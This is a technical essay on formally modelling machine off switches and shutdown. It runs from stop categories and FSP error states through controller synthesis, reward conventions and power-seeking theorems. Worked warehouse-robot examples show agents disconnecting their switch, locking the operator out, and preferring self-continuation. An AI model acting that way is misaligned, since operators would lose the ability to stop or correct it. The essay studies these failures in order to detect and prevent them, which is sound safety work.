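IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three categories of stop, according to a summary on Schneider Electric's website. A category 0 stop immediately cuts the power to the actuators, the parts that move the machine. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt but leaves the power on.

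After a category 2 stop, the motors may be holding the machine in position, so the self-loop represents a machine that is running without moving. This is a livelock in the sense of van Glabbeek and colleagues. An emergency stop must normally be category 0 or 1, but IEC allows an exception where cutting the power would create a new risk, as it might with a raised load. The power may then stay on, but the machine must monitor whether it remains at a standstill and safely cut the power if it moves. A model of this exception needs a state Held with a self-loop and a second transition to Off, taken if the machine starts to move.

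A self-transition on Held also implies that the machine's position does not change, which engineers have to ensure. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires that a stopped part either stay in its stopping position until someone operates the controls or drift only in ways that are harmless.

### What the machine remembers after a restart

A rule that resetting must not start the machine does not specify the state from which it later starts. *Stop Categories*, from the manual of the robot-arm maker Universal Robots, describes a category 2 stop that keeps the robot on its trajectory so it can continue from where it stopped. *How machines stop in emergency situations*, a Control Design trade article about the American standard NFPA 79, states that a category 0 stop requires a reset to the initial state.

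To let the warehouse robot resume where it stopped, the model needs a separate off state for each place where a press can stop it, such as Off-at-dock and Off-in-aisle. A single Off state does not record where the robot was, so the effect of *start* cannot depend on that location. A latch preserves this information because a press changes only the extra bit.

A robot that resumes may also remember that someone stopped it. If its state includes a memory bit for this, its policy can choose *work* before the first stop and *disable* after the first restart. With the original robot, which has no monitor, the path from Working through a press, a reset and a start then ends in Disabled, and AG EF off fails. This path exists only if the model includes the restart, so a modeller who removed restarts to test permanence must put them back to test reachability.

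If the restart returns the robot to its initial state and erases its memory, the robot can no longer follow this policy, because its second run starts exactly like its first. However, a robot without that memory may repeat whatever made the operator press the switch. Isolating a machine from its power supply does not guarantee that its memory is erased, because the Machinery Regulation lets some circuits stay connected to protect information.

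The rest of the warehouse does not return to its initial state either. After the restart, a box the robot dropped in the aisle is still there, and the robot can read any note it saved on another computer before the stop.

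## Off as an error state

An error state is one the system should not reach, whereas a terminal or absorbing state is one where the system goes no further. A verifier reports any path it finds to an error state as a fault, and a program that computes a controller from the model looks for a controller that never enters such a state. If the modeller marks Off as an error, the verifier therefore reports the off switch as a fault, and the computed controller avoids shutdown.

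### Filling in missing transitions

Modellers often add an error state to fill gaps in a model. The warehouse robot's table of moves, for instance, has no entry for the pair (Off, *work*), so its transition function, which gives the next state for each state and action, is partial. To complete the function, the modeller can add a new state called a sink, send every missing pair there, and make every action in the sink lead back to it.

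Programs handle such gaps with exceptions. If a warehouse program sends a work command to a robot that is switched off, the call has no sensible result to return, so it raises an exception. Another part of the program may catch the exception and carry on, which makes the exception just another transition. If nothing catches it, the program ends, and a model of the program would show this as an error state.

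In both devices, the error comes one step after Off, when the robot tries to work while off. Being off is not itself an error. This distinction is easy to miss because the robot stays put in both Off and the sink. A modeller who uses the sink as Off to have one fewer state makes every shutdown an error.

### STOP, END and ERROR in FSP

*Concurrency* (Magee and Kramer, 2006) describes systems in FSP, a notation similar to CSP. A tool called LTSA turns these descriptions into transition systems and checks them. An FSP process can finish in END, STOP or ERROR. END corresponds to CSP's SKIP, while STOP, according to Imperial College London's *FSP Language Specification*, is a premature halt, usually caused by deadlock. ERROR marks a fault that the modeller has anticipated. Imperial College London's *Safety Properties* gives the example of an electronic badge whose infrared transmitter can handle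 only one command at a time, so a second command that arrives before the transmitter has acknowledged or cancelled the first leads to ERROR.

STOP and ERROR both lack outgoing transitions. Imperial College London's *FSP Semantics* distinguishes them by their alphabets, the sets of actions they take part in. As in CSP, components perform a shared action together or not at all. ERROR's alphabet contains every action in the system, and ERROR performs none of them, so one component in ERROR halts the whole system. When a component is in STOP, the others can still perform any action they don't share with it.

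If Off is STOP or END, the conveyor and the second robot in the warehouse can carry on after a press. A verifier can then check whether the stopped robot stays off and whether it blocks the aisle. If Off is ERROR, the model of the entire warehouse ends with the press, so the verifier cannot examine anything afterwards, including a restart.

LTSA's safety check searches the combined system breadth-first and, according to Imperial College London's *Analysis functions*, displays the shortest sequence of actions that leads to a deadlock or a violation. *Safety and Liveness Properties* (Janicki, 2025) includes an actuator with the same flaw as the badge transmitter, and for it that sequence is *command*, *command*. END passes the safety check but fails LTSA's separate progress check, which requires certain actions to keep occurring, because nothing occurs after END. A robot with an orderly off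 switch therefore fails the requirement that it always go on to move another box, which is the correct result because someone may turn it off.

The difference between STOP and END can disappear when LTSA minimises a model. The language specification gives the example of a process that either halts and goes to STOP or finishes and goes to END. Minimisation merges the two states, so both actions lead to END. If the modeller minimises the warehouse model before checking it, a jammed robot may count as one that has shut down properly.

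FSP can also add error states automatically. If a modeller writes *property* in front of a process, every action that the process does not allow in a given state leads from that state to ERROR. MTSA's *fsp_keywords* documents the same keyword for a related tool. We can use it to express obedience to a stop signal:

OBEY = (work → OBEY | press → PRESSED)
PRESSED = (press → PRESSED)

The only missing transition is *work* in PRESSED, so the system reaches ERROR exactly when the robot works after a press. A property process observes the system without restricting it. For the warehouse robot, the shortest sequence that leads to ERROR is *disable*, *press*, *work*. Kupferman and Vardi call such a sequence a bad prefix. Every run that violates a safety property has one, so a verifier can always demonstrate the violation with a finite trace.

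Marking Off itself as ERROR does little harm in a verifier, because the tool only reports what it finds. An engineer can even mark it this way deliberately, to see the shortest path by which the robot could end up off. The marking becomes a problem when a program acts on it.

### Computing a controller that avoids errors

A synthesis tool computes a controller from a model and a list of errors. It treats the model as a safety game between the controller, which picks the robot's actions, and the environment, which picks among their possible outcomes. In the warehouse, the environment includes the operator. The controller wins if the system never enters an error state. The algorithm has three steps:

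1. Put every error state into a set L of losing states.
2. Add each state in which every available action has at least one possible outcome in L.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

If the starting state is outside L, a winning controller exists. In each state outside L, it can choose any action whose outcomes all lie outside L. According to *Reactive Supervisory Control of Open Discrete-event Systems* (2018), the computation takes time proportional to the number of states and transitions, and the winner can base each choice on the current state alone. The game is determined, so one of the two sides always has a winning strategy.

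When the algorithm runs on the original warehouse robot with Off as the error state, L starts as {Off}. In Working, *work* may lead to Off because the operator may press the switch, and *press the switch itself* always leads there. But *disable* leads to Disabled, which is outside L, so Working is not added to L. Disabled is not added either, because its only action leads back to it. The first round adds nothing, so the algorithm stops. The only action it permits in Working is *disable*, so the computed controller disconnects the switch in its first step and then moves boxes forever.

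This robot disables the switch because that is the only way to meet the specification. It has no wish to keep working and receives no reward for doing so, although rewards can lead to the same behaviour. The result would be the same if the chance of a press were one in a million instead of 10%, because the algorithm checks only whether an outcome is possible.

If the robot has no *disable* action, Working joins L in the first round, and the tool reports that no controller can avoid the error. The hardware cut-off leads to the same result in two rounds. Disabled joins L in the first, because the operator can now cut the power there, and Working joins in the second, because all three of its actions may lead into L.

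An engineer can use this to test for non-refusal by marking Off as the error state and running the synthesis tool. The robot passes if the tool finds no controller, because the game is determined and the operator must then have a strategy that turns the robot off whatever it does. The number of rounds also limits how long the robot can delay. With the cut-off, Working joins L in the second round, so the operator needs at most two steps. If the tool does find a controller, that controller is a plan for evading shutdown, which the engineer can study without installing it.

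### Making refusal the error

Suppose instead that the error is the robot still running after the operator has pressed the switch. The original model has no state for this, because pressing the switch in Disabled changes nothing. We therefore add a state, Ignored, which the system enters if the operator presses the switch in Disabled. We also give Off a *wait* action that leads back to Off.

L now starts as {Ignored}. The first round adds Disabled, because its only action is *work* and the operator may press the switch in the meantime, which leads to Ignored. It does not add Working, because *work* leads from there to Working or Off, and neither is in L. The second round adds nothing. The controller may choose *work* or *press the switch itself*, but never *disable*, so it leaves the switch connected.

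The *wait* action keeps step 2 from accidentally adding Off to the losing states. If Off has no actions, then every action available in Off trivially leads into L, so the step, read literally, adds Off. All three actions in Working may then lead into L, and the tool reports that no safe controller exists. A terminal Off can therefore become an error even though nobody marked it as one, unless the tool treats terminal states separately.

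The new error also leaves a loophole. Suppose the robot can enter a state, Locked, in which it has locked the operator out of the room and keeps moving boxes. No one can press the switch in Locked, so the system never reaches Ignored from there, and the algorithm permits the robot to lock the door. But non-refusal forbids preventing the stop signal as well as ignoring it. To cover both, the modeller can mark Disabled and Locked as errors, which makes it a fault to run without a working switch that the operator can reach.

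This stricter requirement can make the controller very cautious. Suppose the cable to the switch may break while the robot works, moving the system from Working to Disabled. The algorithm treats chance as part of the environment and assumes the worst case, so *work* may now lead into L. The only safe action left is *press the switch itself*, so the computed controller turns the robot off before it has moved any boxes. If the cable almost never breaks, an engineer would probably prefer a method that uses the probabilities.

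### Marked states in supervisory control

Control engineers have their own theory for such problems. Ramadge and Wonham founded it for factories, computer systems and communication networks, and surveyed it in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989). *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2016) formally relates it to the synthesis problems that computer scientists had studied largely separately.

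Ramadge and Wonham call the machine to be controlled the plant. The plant generates events spontaneously, and a supervisor observes them and decides which may come next. The supervisor can forbid controllable events, such as the start of a job, but not uncontrollable ones, such as a breakdown. (They call this "disabling", which could be confused with the robot's *disable* action.) It also cannot make an event happen. If an uncontrollable event leads from some state to a bad state, the supervisor has to keep the plant out of both.

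The modeller also chooses a set of marked states, which represent completed tasks. A system is nonblocking if every reachable state has a path to a marked state, written AG EF marked in temporal logic notation. To meet both requirements, the synthesis procedure removes the bad states and the states with no path to a marked one. It then checks again, because each removal may cut off other states from the marked ones. Ramadge and Wonham show that the procedure ends with the least restrictive solution, which may be empty.

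One example is a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms with one-way doors, each usable by only one of the animals. The supervisor can close every door except one of the cat's. It must keep the animals from being in the same room at once and make sure that both can always return to their starting rooms. In the solution, once the mouse leaves its room, the supervisor shuts the cat in and admits the mouse only to rooms from which it can get back. The supervisor would have to keep the mouse out of a room with no way back even if nothing bad could happen there.

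An off state with no exit acts as an error state if it is unmarked, even if the modeller never calls it an error. Ramadge and Wonham's basic machine has the states Idle, Working and Down, and only Idle is marked. A breakdown leads from Working to Down and a repair leads back to Idle, so the machine is nonblocking. Suppose an operator's press replaces the breakdown, and an Off state with no exit replaces Down. Off has no path to Idle, so the supervisor must keep the machine out of it. The supervisor cannot forbid the press, so it must forbid *start* to keep the machine out of Working as well. The machine then stays in Idle forever. Marking Off, or adding a restart from Off to Idle, lets the machine work again.

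Suppose the supervisor can forbid any of the warehouse robot's actions but not the operator's press, and the robot again cannot leave Off. The outcome then depends on which states the modeller marks.

| Marked states | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Off | the supervisor forbids *disable* |
| Working and Off | the supervisor forbids *disable* |
| Working and Disabled | no supervisor exists |
| all three | the supervisor permits everything, including *disable* |

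If Off is the only marked state, the nonblocking requirement is AG EF off, so the supervisor enforces the reachability test. Marking Working and Disabled instead seems natural if a completed task means boxes moved. This makes Off a state to avoid, but the operator may press the switch before the robot has disconnected it, and the supervisor cannot force *disable* to happen first. In the safety game, the controller chooses the action itself, and *disable* takes effect before the operator can respond.

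### Forcible events and emergency stops

Many real controllers issue commands, so *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (Reniers and Cai, 2024) lets the supervisor force certain events, called forcible events, before any others can happen. A forcible event may also be one that the supervisor cannot forbid. The paper's example is landing a plane, which someone can order within 15 minutes but nobody can prevent indefinitely. An emergency stop also fits, since an operator can force it and the robot's supervisor should not be able to forbid it.

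In the ordinary theory, every uncontrollable event that may occur must keep the plant within its permitted behaviour. Reniers and Cai add an alternative in which some forcible event keeps the plant within that behaviour and the supervisor excludes every non-forcible event.

Suppose a robot at its dock, which is a marked state, can enter an aisle where a person may step out in front of it. Stepping out is uncontrollable and leads to the state Person-ahead. From there, the uncontrollable event *collide* leads to a crash and the forcible event *stop* leads to Off. A supervisor that can only forbid events must keep the robot out of the aisle, because it cannot rule out a collision once the robot is there. If the supervisor can force *stop*, and Off is also marked, it can let the robot in and stop it when someone appears.

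If the modeller leaves Off unmarked and with no exit, this solution no longer works. Off becomes a bad state, so the supervisor can't use *stop* as an emergency stop. Reniers and Cai's algorithm records the states in which it relies on forcing, and a recorded state becomes bad as soon as all its forcible events lead to bad states. Person-ahead therefore becomes bad, as does the aisle, and the supervisor keeps the robot at its dock.

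Forcing can also work against the operator. When Working and Disabled are the marked states, no ordinary supervisor exists for the warehouse robot. But if *disable* is forcible, a supervisor does exist, and it forces *disable* in the first step, before anyone can press the switch.

How well forcing represents a real emergency stop depends on which events the stop can pre-empt. In *Supervisory control of timed discrete-event systems* (Brandin and Wonham, 1994), a forcible event can pre-empt the tick of a global clock. The stop then happens before the next tick, but if it pre-empts only the tick, a collision may still happen before the stop. In Reniers and Cai's model, the stop also comes before the collision, which is too optimistic for a heavy robot that needs two metres to brake. The modeller would have to represent the braking distance separately.

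*Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) considers supervisors that cannot distinguish between some histories. If the robot's sensors cannot tell an empty aisle from one with a person in it, the supervisor must force *stop* in both situations or in neither. The paper gives an example in which combining the sets of events suitable for forcing in each possible history does not give the right decision.

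### Halting as a response to faults

Some halts can reasonably be treated as errors. *Principles of Model Checking* describes terminal states in parallel systems as undesirable and mostly the result of design errors, because such systems normally run without end. If a warehouse robot stops mid-aisle although nobody pressed a button, its owner will want the verifier to report the halt. To allow this, the modeller can split Off into Off-by-press and Halted, and mark only Halted as an error.

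If the modeller marks both Halted and Ignored as error states, the safety game gives the result most owners would want. The controller cannot choose *disable*, which may lead to Ignored, or *press the switch itself*, which now leads to Halted. It can only choose *work*, and it stops when the operator presses the switch.

But some halts that nobody requested are the right response to a fault. If the cable to the switch may break, the robot's only safe action is to press its own switch. Marking Halted as an error rules out that action, so the algorithm finds no controller. A model of such a robot needs to distinguish halts that are faults from halts that prevent them.

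*Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983) builds fault-tolerant systems from processors that halt automatically in response to any internal failure, before its effects become visible, so that faults don't spread. In a model of such a processor, the error state is a wrong output, and the processor enters the halted state to avoid it. This makes the rest of the system much easier to design than if a failed component could behave arbitrarily, for example by sending contradictory messages to different recipients. Such arbitrary behaviour is called a Byzantine failure, and Schneider's *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* gives protocols for both fail-stop and Byzantine failures.

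Schneider's *Byzantine Generals in Action* lists two further properties of fail-stop processors. Each processor can detect whether another has halted because of a failure, and a predefined part of each processor's storage survives the failure and remains readable by the others. If the robots in the warehouse had both properties, a robot waiting at the end of the aisle could detect that the other had halted, read its last recorded position, and take a different route.

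Engineers can only approximate a fail-stop processor, so Schlichting and Schneider aim for one that behaves correctly with high probability. The automatic halt also responds only to processor failures. If a working processor correctly runs a program that sends the robot to the wrong aisle, the processor has not failed, and the robot keeps going until someone presses the switch.

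## What the agent is paid for being off

A synthesis tool that treats Off as an error disconnects the warehouse robot's switch even if the chance of a press is one in a million. A robot that maximises reward weighs the chance of a press against the reward it would give up to prevent one. Its choice therefore depends on the reward it receives in Off, which the transitions do not specify.

### Why the usual number is zero

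Some tasks in reinforcement learning come in episodes, such as one game or one trip through a maze, and others never end. To cover both with one formula, textbooks treat the end of an episode as entry into an absorbing state that gives zero reward at every later step. Adding zeros doesn't change a sum, so the total reward is the same whether we stop counting at the end of the episode or count forever. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) states this convention in symbols.

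The zero affects the agent's choices because the agent compares it with what it would get by carrying on. Ending the episode is a loss if each remaining step would give a reward of 1, and a gain if each would give −1. Designers often use this deliberately. A maze robot that loses a point per step learns to get out quickly, and a program that earns a point for every step it keeps a pole balanced learns to make the episode last. A designer who adds an off switch to an existing task may never have thought about the zero, but it now determines whether the agent gains or loses by being turned off.

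### Three values for the warehouse robot

Let Off be absorbing and pay r at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, being in Off is worth r/(1 − 0.9) = 10r, and being in Disabled, where the robot earns 1 forever, is worth 10. In Working, the robot's options have the following values:

- *Disable* pays nothing now and leads to Disabled, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.
- *Press the switch itself* pays nothing now and leads to Off, so it is worth 0.9 × 10r = 9r.
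- Working on until the operator presses the switch has a value V. The robot earns 1 now. At the next step it is still working with probability 0.9, which is worth V, or off with probability 0.1, which is worth 10r. So V = 1 + 0.9(0.9V + 0.1 × 10r), which gives V = (1 + 0.9r)/0.19.

| Reward in Off | Disable | Press the switch itself | Work on | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 9 | 0 | 5.26 | disable |
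| r = 1 | 9 | 9 | 10 | work on |
| r = 2 | 9 | 18 | 14.74 | press |

So under the usual convention, the robot disables its switch. Setting the values equal in pairs gives the points where its choice changes. It disables the switch if r is below 0.789, leaves it alone if r is between 0.789 and 1.235, and presses it if r is above 1.235.

For a general discount factor γ and a probability p of a press at each step, the lower threshold is γ − (1 − γ)²/(γp) and the upper one is 1/(γ(1 − p)). If γ rises to 0.99, the lower threshold rises to 0.989 and the upper one falls to 1.122, so the range in which the robot leaves the switch alone shrinks from 0.446 to 0.133. A patient robot cares little about the one box it fails to move while it disconnects the switch, and a lot about the long future afterwards. (Thornley has a more general result on patience and shutdown.)

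The lower threshold also depends on p. At γ = 0.9 and r = 0, the robot disconnects the switch only if p is above about 1.2%. If presses are rarer than that, preventing them isn't worth a step without reward. At γ = 0.99, p only needs to be above about 0.01%.

### Subtracting the same amount from every reward

Adding a constant to every reward in a task that never ends does not change what the agent should do, because every option gains the same total. In an episodic task it can, because the constant is usually added only to the steps before the end.

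Suppose r = 0 and the designer subtracts 2 from the reward for every step on which the robot is running, perhaps to account for electricity. Working now gives a reward of −1, and disabling or pressing the switch gives −2. Disabling the switch is worth −2 + 0.9 × (−10) = −11 in total, continuing to work is worth −1/0.19 = −5.26, and pressing the switch is worth −2, so the robot presses it.

If the designer subtracts 2 from every step, including those in Off, the values are −11, −14.74 and −20. Each is 20 lower than in the first row of the table, so the robot still disables the switch. Subtracting 2 only from the steps when the robot is running affects its choice in the same way as adding 2 to each step in Off. Subtracting 1 from those running steps instead of 2 would have made it leave the switch alone.

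### Death in universal agents

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) found the same dependence in a model with no off state. It studies AIXI, an idealized agent that can learn any computable environment but that no computer can run. AIXI predicts what it will perceive next with a semimeasure, which is like a probability distribution except that the probabilities may add up to less than 1. Because of the halting problem, no universal predictor of the required kind has probabilities that always add up to 1.

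Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. In their formalism, an agent is a function from histories to actions, and each history it acts on must end in a percept (an observation and a reward). If no percept arrives, the function has no input, so the agent never acts again. The probability of death at time t is therefore 1 minus the total probability of all possible percepts at t.

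They then compare this with a model in which death is an explicit state, represented by a special percept that has reward 0, receives all the missing probability, and repeats forever once it occurs. They prove that every policy has the same value in both models. In the warehouse robot example, if we delete Off and leave the 10% unassigned, that 10% adds nothing to the value of continuing to work. The value is therefore V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9V = 5.26, the same as we got for an Off state with reward 0. An agent can therefore act as though death had reward 0 even if nobody specified that reward or represented death in the model.

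Giving death a reward of 0 leads to two opposite theorems about AIμ, a version of the agent that knows its true environment. If rewards are never negative, AIμ avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, provided that some other action has a nonzero value. If rewards are always negative, AIμ takes such an action whenever one is available. Moving the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] thus turns a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one. Martin and colleagues call this surprising, because in the standard setup such a shift leaves an agent's preferences unchanged. Here the reward for death stays at 0 when the others move, because it isn't one of the rewards the designer can see and shift.

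AIXI doesn't know its environment and has to learn how dangerous it is. This is difficult because only its own death could raise its belief in a deadly environment relative to an otherwise identical safe one, and it cannot learn from dying. Each risky step it survives is evidence for the safe environment. Martin and colleagues prove that its estimate of the chance of death, along the course of action it follows, tends to zero whatever the true chance is. It may still believe that other actions would kill it, because it gets no evidence that an action is safe if it never takes it.

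Suppose the warehouse robot learns in this way and starts with even odds between a 10% chance of a press at each step and no chance. After 50 steps without a press, it gives the 10% chance a probability of about 0.5%. If r = 0 and the robot can first disconnect its switch after 13 steps or more, it leaves the switch connected, because by then it values continuing to work at more than 9. The true value is still 5.26. An engineer who saw this might conclude that the robot had no objection to being turned off, when in fact it had underestimated the risk.

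Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device. These would give an agent a reason to end its own existence, which it might do once it became competent enough, before it could improve itself into something dangerous. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk and that a relatively safe way for it to destroy itself is hard to design. Gunter and colleagues consider such an agent fairly safe but not very useful, since it shuts down instead of doing its tasks.

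### Survival bias in imitation learning

The implicit zero has also caused errors in practical learning algorithms. In adversarial imitation learning, a program learns from an expert's demonstrations without being told the expert's rewards. A network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a given step came from the expert, and the learner's reward for that step increases with D. Kostrikov and colleagues showed in 2018 that the usual formulas for this reward favour long or short episodes regardless of what the expert did.

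One common reward formula is −log(1 − D), which is never negative. The learner gets zero reward after an episode ends, so it gains by delaying the end. Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate this with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. The learner can also go back from the second state to the first, but that step gets almost no reward because the expert never takes it. The step from the first state to the second gets a reward of about 0.3, and the step to the goal gets about 0.48.

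With a discount factor of 0.99, copying the expert earns about 0.77 in total. Going back once before finishing earns about 1.06, and looping forever earns about 15. The expert's route is better than a single detour only if the reward for the first step is less than about 2% of the reward for reaching the goal.

The other common formula, log D, is never positive, so the learner gains by ending the episode as soon as it can. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two effects survival bias and termination bias. Allowing both positive and negative rewards doesn't remove the problem. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner's steps from the expert's, so most rewards are negative, and Kostrikov and colleagues report that learners commonly finish episodes early instead of imitating the expert.

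These biases can also make an algorithm look better than it is. When the task is to keep a simulated robot on its feet, a learner that receives any positive reward per step will tend to keep it standing, even if the discriminator has learned nothing about the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues warn that good performance on such tasks is weak evidence that the imitation works.

Their remedy is to learn the reward for the absorbing state along with all the others. They add one number to the description of each state, set to 1 in the absorbing state and 0 elsewhere, so the discriminator can judge whether the expert would have ended the episode there. If the learned reward is r, the end of an episode adds γr/(1 − γ) to the total, which is 9r when γ = 0.9, as with the warehouse robot. They found training much less stable when they inserted this formula directly than when the algorithm worked out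 the value step by step.

*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes that the remedy turns a finite task into an infinite one and requires extra software around each environment. The 2020 paper on neutral rewards points out that it doesn't distinguish between different kinds of ending. A single absorbing state gives the same reward whether an episode ends in success or failure. A warehouse robot trained this way from demonstrations could not value an orderly shutdown at the dock differently from a shutdown in the aisle.

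### Time limits mistaken for shutdown

Training runs often end because a time limit expires, even though the task itself has not ended. If the algorithm treats this cutoff as entry into a zero-reward state, it ignores any rewards the agent would have received afterwards. It therefore underestimates a state's value if those rewards would have been positive overall, and overestimates it if they would have been negative.

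In the warehouse example with r = 0, the simulator might cut each run short with probability 0.2 at every step. If the algorithm treats each cut as an ending worth zero, the robot learns as though its discount factor were 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Disabling the switch then appears to be worth 2.57 and working 2.84, so the robot learns to leave the switch connected. If the algorithm instead adds the estimated value of the state in which the run was cut, the values return to 9 and 5.26, and the robot learns to disable the switch. A robot may therefore appear cooperative because of a bug that a later version of the software fixes.

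Reinforcement-learning software used to report both kinds of ending with a single flag called *done*. Gymnasium, a widely used programming interface for training environments, now reports them separately, as *terminated* and *truncated*. The designer still has to decide whether pressing the off switch counts as termination or truncation. If it counts as truncation, the algorithm values the press as if the robot had kept running, which removes the loss from being turned off.

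### What the power-seeking theorems count

So far we have fixed the rewards and looked for the robot's best choice. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) instead fix the environment and ask what is optimal for most reward functions. They prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, keeping a range of options available is optimal for most reward functions. Many environments in which an agent can be shut down have these symmetries.

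Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), models shutdown as a terminal state, which in this literature means a state that leads only to itself. It is one of the environment's 1-cycles, the states in which an agent can remain forever. The thesis considers agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Only the rewards in the cycle where such an agent ends up matter, because the effect of rewards received on the way there becomes negligible.

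Suppose a robot can either press its own switch, which leads to Off, or drive into a hall. From the hall it can reach the dock, the charger or the window, and it can stay in any of them forever. Any four different numbers can be assigned as rewards to these three places and Off in 24 ways. Off gets the highest number in 6 of them, so the robot shuts down in those 6 and avoids shutdown in the other 18. With n places to stay besides Off, the fraction of assignments that favour avoiding shutdown is n/(n + 1).

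In the theorem, "most" means most of the permutations of a reward function. Mathematicians call the set of these permutations the function's orbit, so *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) calls the framework the Orbital Markov Model. Across the orbit, Off receives each reward value equally often, so the theorem doesn't depend on the convention of giving Off zero reward. If we do fix Off at zero, the robot always avoids Off when every other reward is positive and always seeks it when every other reward is negative.

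Roughly, the power of a state is the value of the best policy from that state, averaged over the possible rewards. If the four rewards in the example are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average reward per step is 1/2 in Off and 3/4 for a robot in the hall, which can choose the best of three places. Most reward functions usually favour seeking power, but Turner's thesis describes an environment in which most do not. This can happen because power is an average, so a few very high values can raise it.

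The theorem gives a weaker result for the original warehouse robot. That robot can end up in only two states, Off and Disabled, because the operator eventually presses the switch if the robot leaves it connected. Exchanging the rewards of the two states reverses the robot's choice, so exactly half of the permutations favour each. The tendency to avoid shutdown appears only if an agent can end up in more states where it is on than where it is off.

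That count depends on how the modeller divides the states. If we split Disabled into three bays in which the robot can stay, avoiding shutdown is the better choice in three quarters of the permutations. If we also split Off into Off-at-dock and Off-in-aisle and let their rewards differ, the fraction drops to three fifths. With enough separate off states, it would fall below half. To apply the theorem to a real agent, we need a reason to count states as distinct or the same, such as whether the agent's inputs differ between them.

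*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement in earlier work that the agent be optimal. Its result covers retargetable decision procedures, which can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing a parameter, such as a reward function. These include every procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utility of outcomes.

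Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only reward functions consistent with the agent's training. Their agent arrives in a new state, where one action always leads to a terminal state. No state has a negative reward. The terminal state did not occur in training, so the training data do not determine its reward.

Suppose that, under a reward function that fits the training data, the agent's best choice is to shut down. Krakovna and Kramar compare the terminal state with a state that the agent could instead keep returning to forever. If the agent is patient enough, the terminal state must have a higher reward than that state, or shutting down would not be the best choice. Swapping the two rewards gives another reward function that fits the training data equally well but under which the agent does not shut down. Each state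 that the agent can keep revisiting allows another swap, so if there are many of these states, reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown outnumber the others.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, examines how far these theorems support the fear that AI will permanently disempower humanity. He argues that the fear rests on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, his name for the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue certain means to their ends far enough to disempower humanity in this way. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it because he also values fairness and the welfare of others.

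He raises five objections to the theorems. They often prove something other than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. They treat agents as clever enough to defeat humanity but model them with simple reinforcement learning, which cannot capture even human thought. They assume almost nothing about the agents' designers. Some of the threats they describe have simple technical fixes. The agents in them have little or no moral understanding or motivation.

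The objection that the theorems prove the wrong thing matters less for shutdown than for catastrophe, because an operator can predict whether a robot will disconnect its switch without showing that it will seek world domination. Thorstad grants that some of the theorems directly support the claim that agents will pursue goals such as avoiding shutdown. He also cites a result by Dmitri Gallow that suggests why. If we assume little about the designers, we can expect a wide range of agents to share only a few goals, such as preserving their options, preserving their current aims and leaving less of the future to chance.

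The theorems Thorstad has in mind include those in earlier papers by Turner and Tadepalli and by Krakovna and Kramar, but these papers partly answer his objections. Retargetability covers agents that are far from optimal and need not be reinforcement learners, so the simplicity of the original model is less of a problem. Restricting the rewards to those consistent with training accounts for some of the designers' influence. But both papers still count permutations, and a majority of permutations isn't a probability. Designers don't choose reward functions by permuting rewards at random, and training might favour some of the compatible goals over others. Thorstad's objection that the theorems don't tell us what designers will actually produce therefore still has force.

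If the warehouse robot gets the same reward for Off as for work, it leaves the switch alone at any discount factor γ below 1 and any chance of a press, because disabling or pressing the switch would lose it one step's reward and gain it nothing. This seems to be the kind of simple technical fix that Thorstad has in mind. But suppose the designer sets the reward for Off at 1 and the reward for work later changes. At γ = 0.9, the robot disables the switch if the reward for work rises to 1.3 and presses it if that reward falls to 0.8. At γ = 0.99, it disables the switch after a rise of only 2%. The fix requires someone to keep the two rewards matched, which the method called utility indifference tries to do automatically.

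### Making off the goal

In *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose deliberately giving Off a high reward. They suggest building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down, and putting obstacles in the way so that the AIs do useful work first. In one example, the shutdown button is locked in a safe, which people offer to open in return for completed tasks. If the AI learns to hack, it will crack the code and turn itself off instead of using its new ability against people.

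Shutdown therefore reveals that the AI has whatever ability it needs to overcome the obstacle. To detect unauthorised internet access, the designers could publish the shutdown procedure on a website. To detect disobedience, they could order the AI not to shut down. Goldstein and Robinson also consider shutdown easier to define and reward than a goal such as human flourishing. In training, the AI could receive a large reward whenever it presses a shutdown button.

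Goldstein and Robinson see another advantage in giving an AI the goal of shutting down. An AI that wants to make a thousand paperclips may never be completely certain that it has made them, and may go on using resources to check, which an AI that has shut down cannot do. An AI that wants to shut down might still disempower people first to make sure it succeeds, but they think that simply trying to shut down would usually be more reliable, because people might stop an attempt to disempower them.

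An AI rewarded for shutdown might still learn to value pressing the button and not the shutdown that follows. It would then have a reason to disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it. A commenter on the draft suggested that an AI that also cares about later shutdowns might try to control the on switch and turn itself on and off forever, or destroy itself so thoroughly that nobody could restart it. Goldstein and Robinson note that an AI seeking only a temporary shutdown may first set up defences against being permanently disabled, and that a shutdown-seeking AI may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal.

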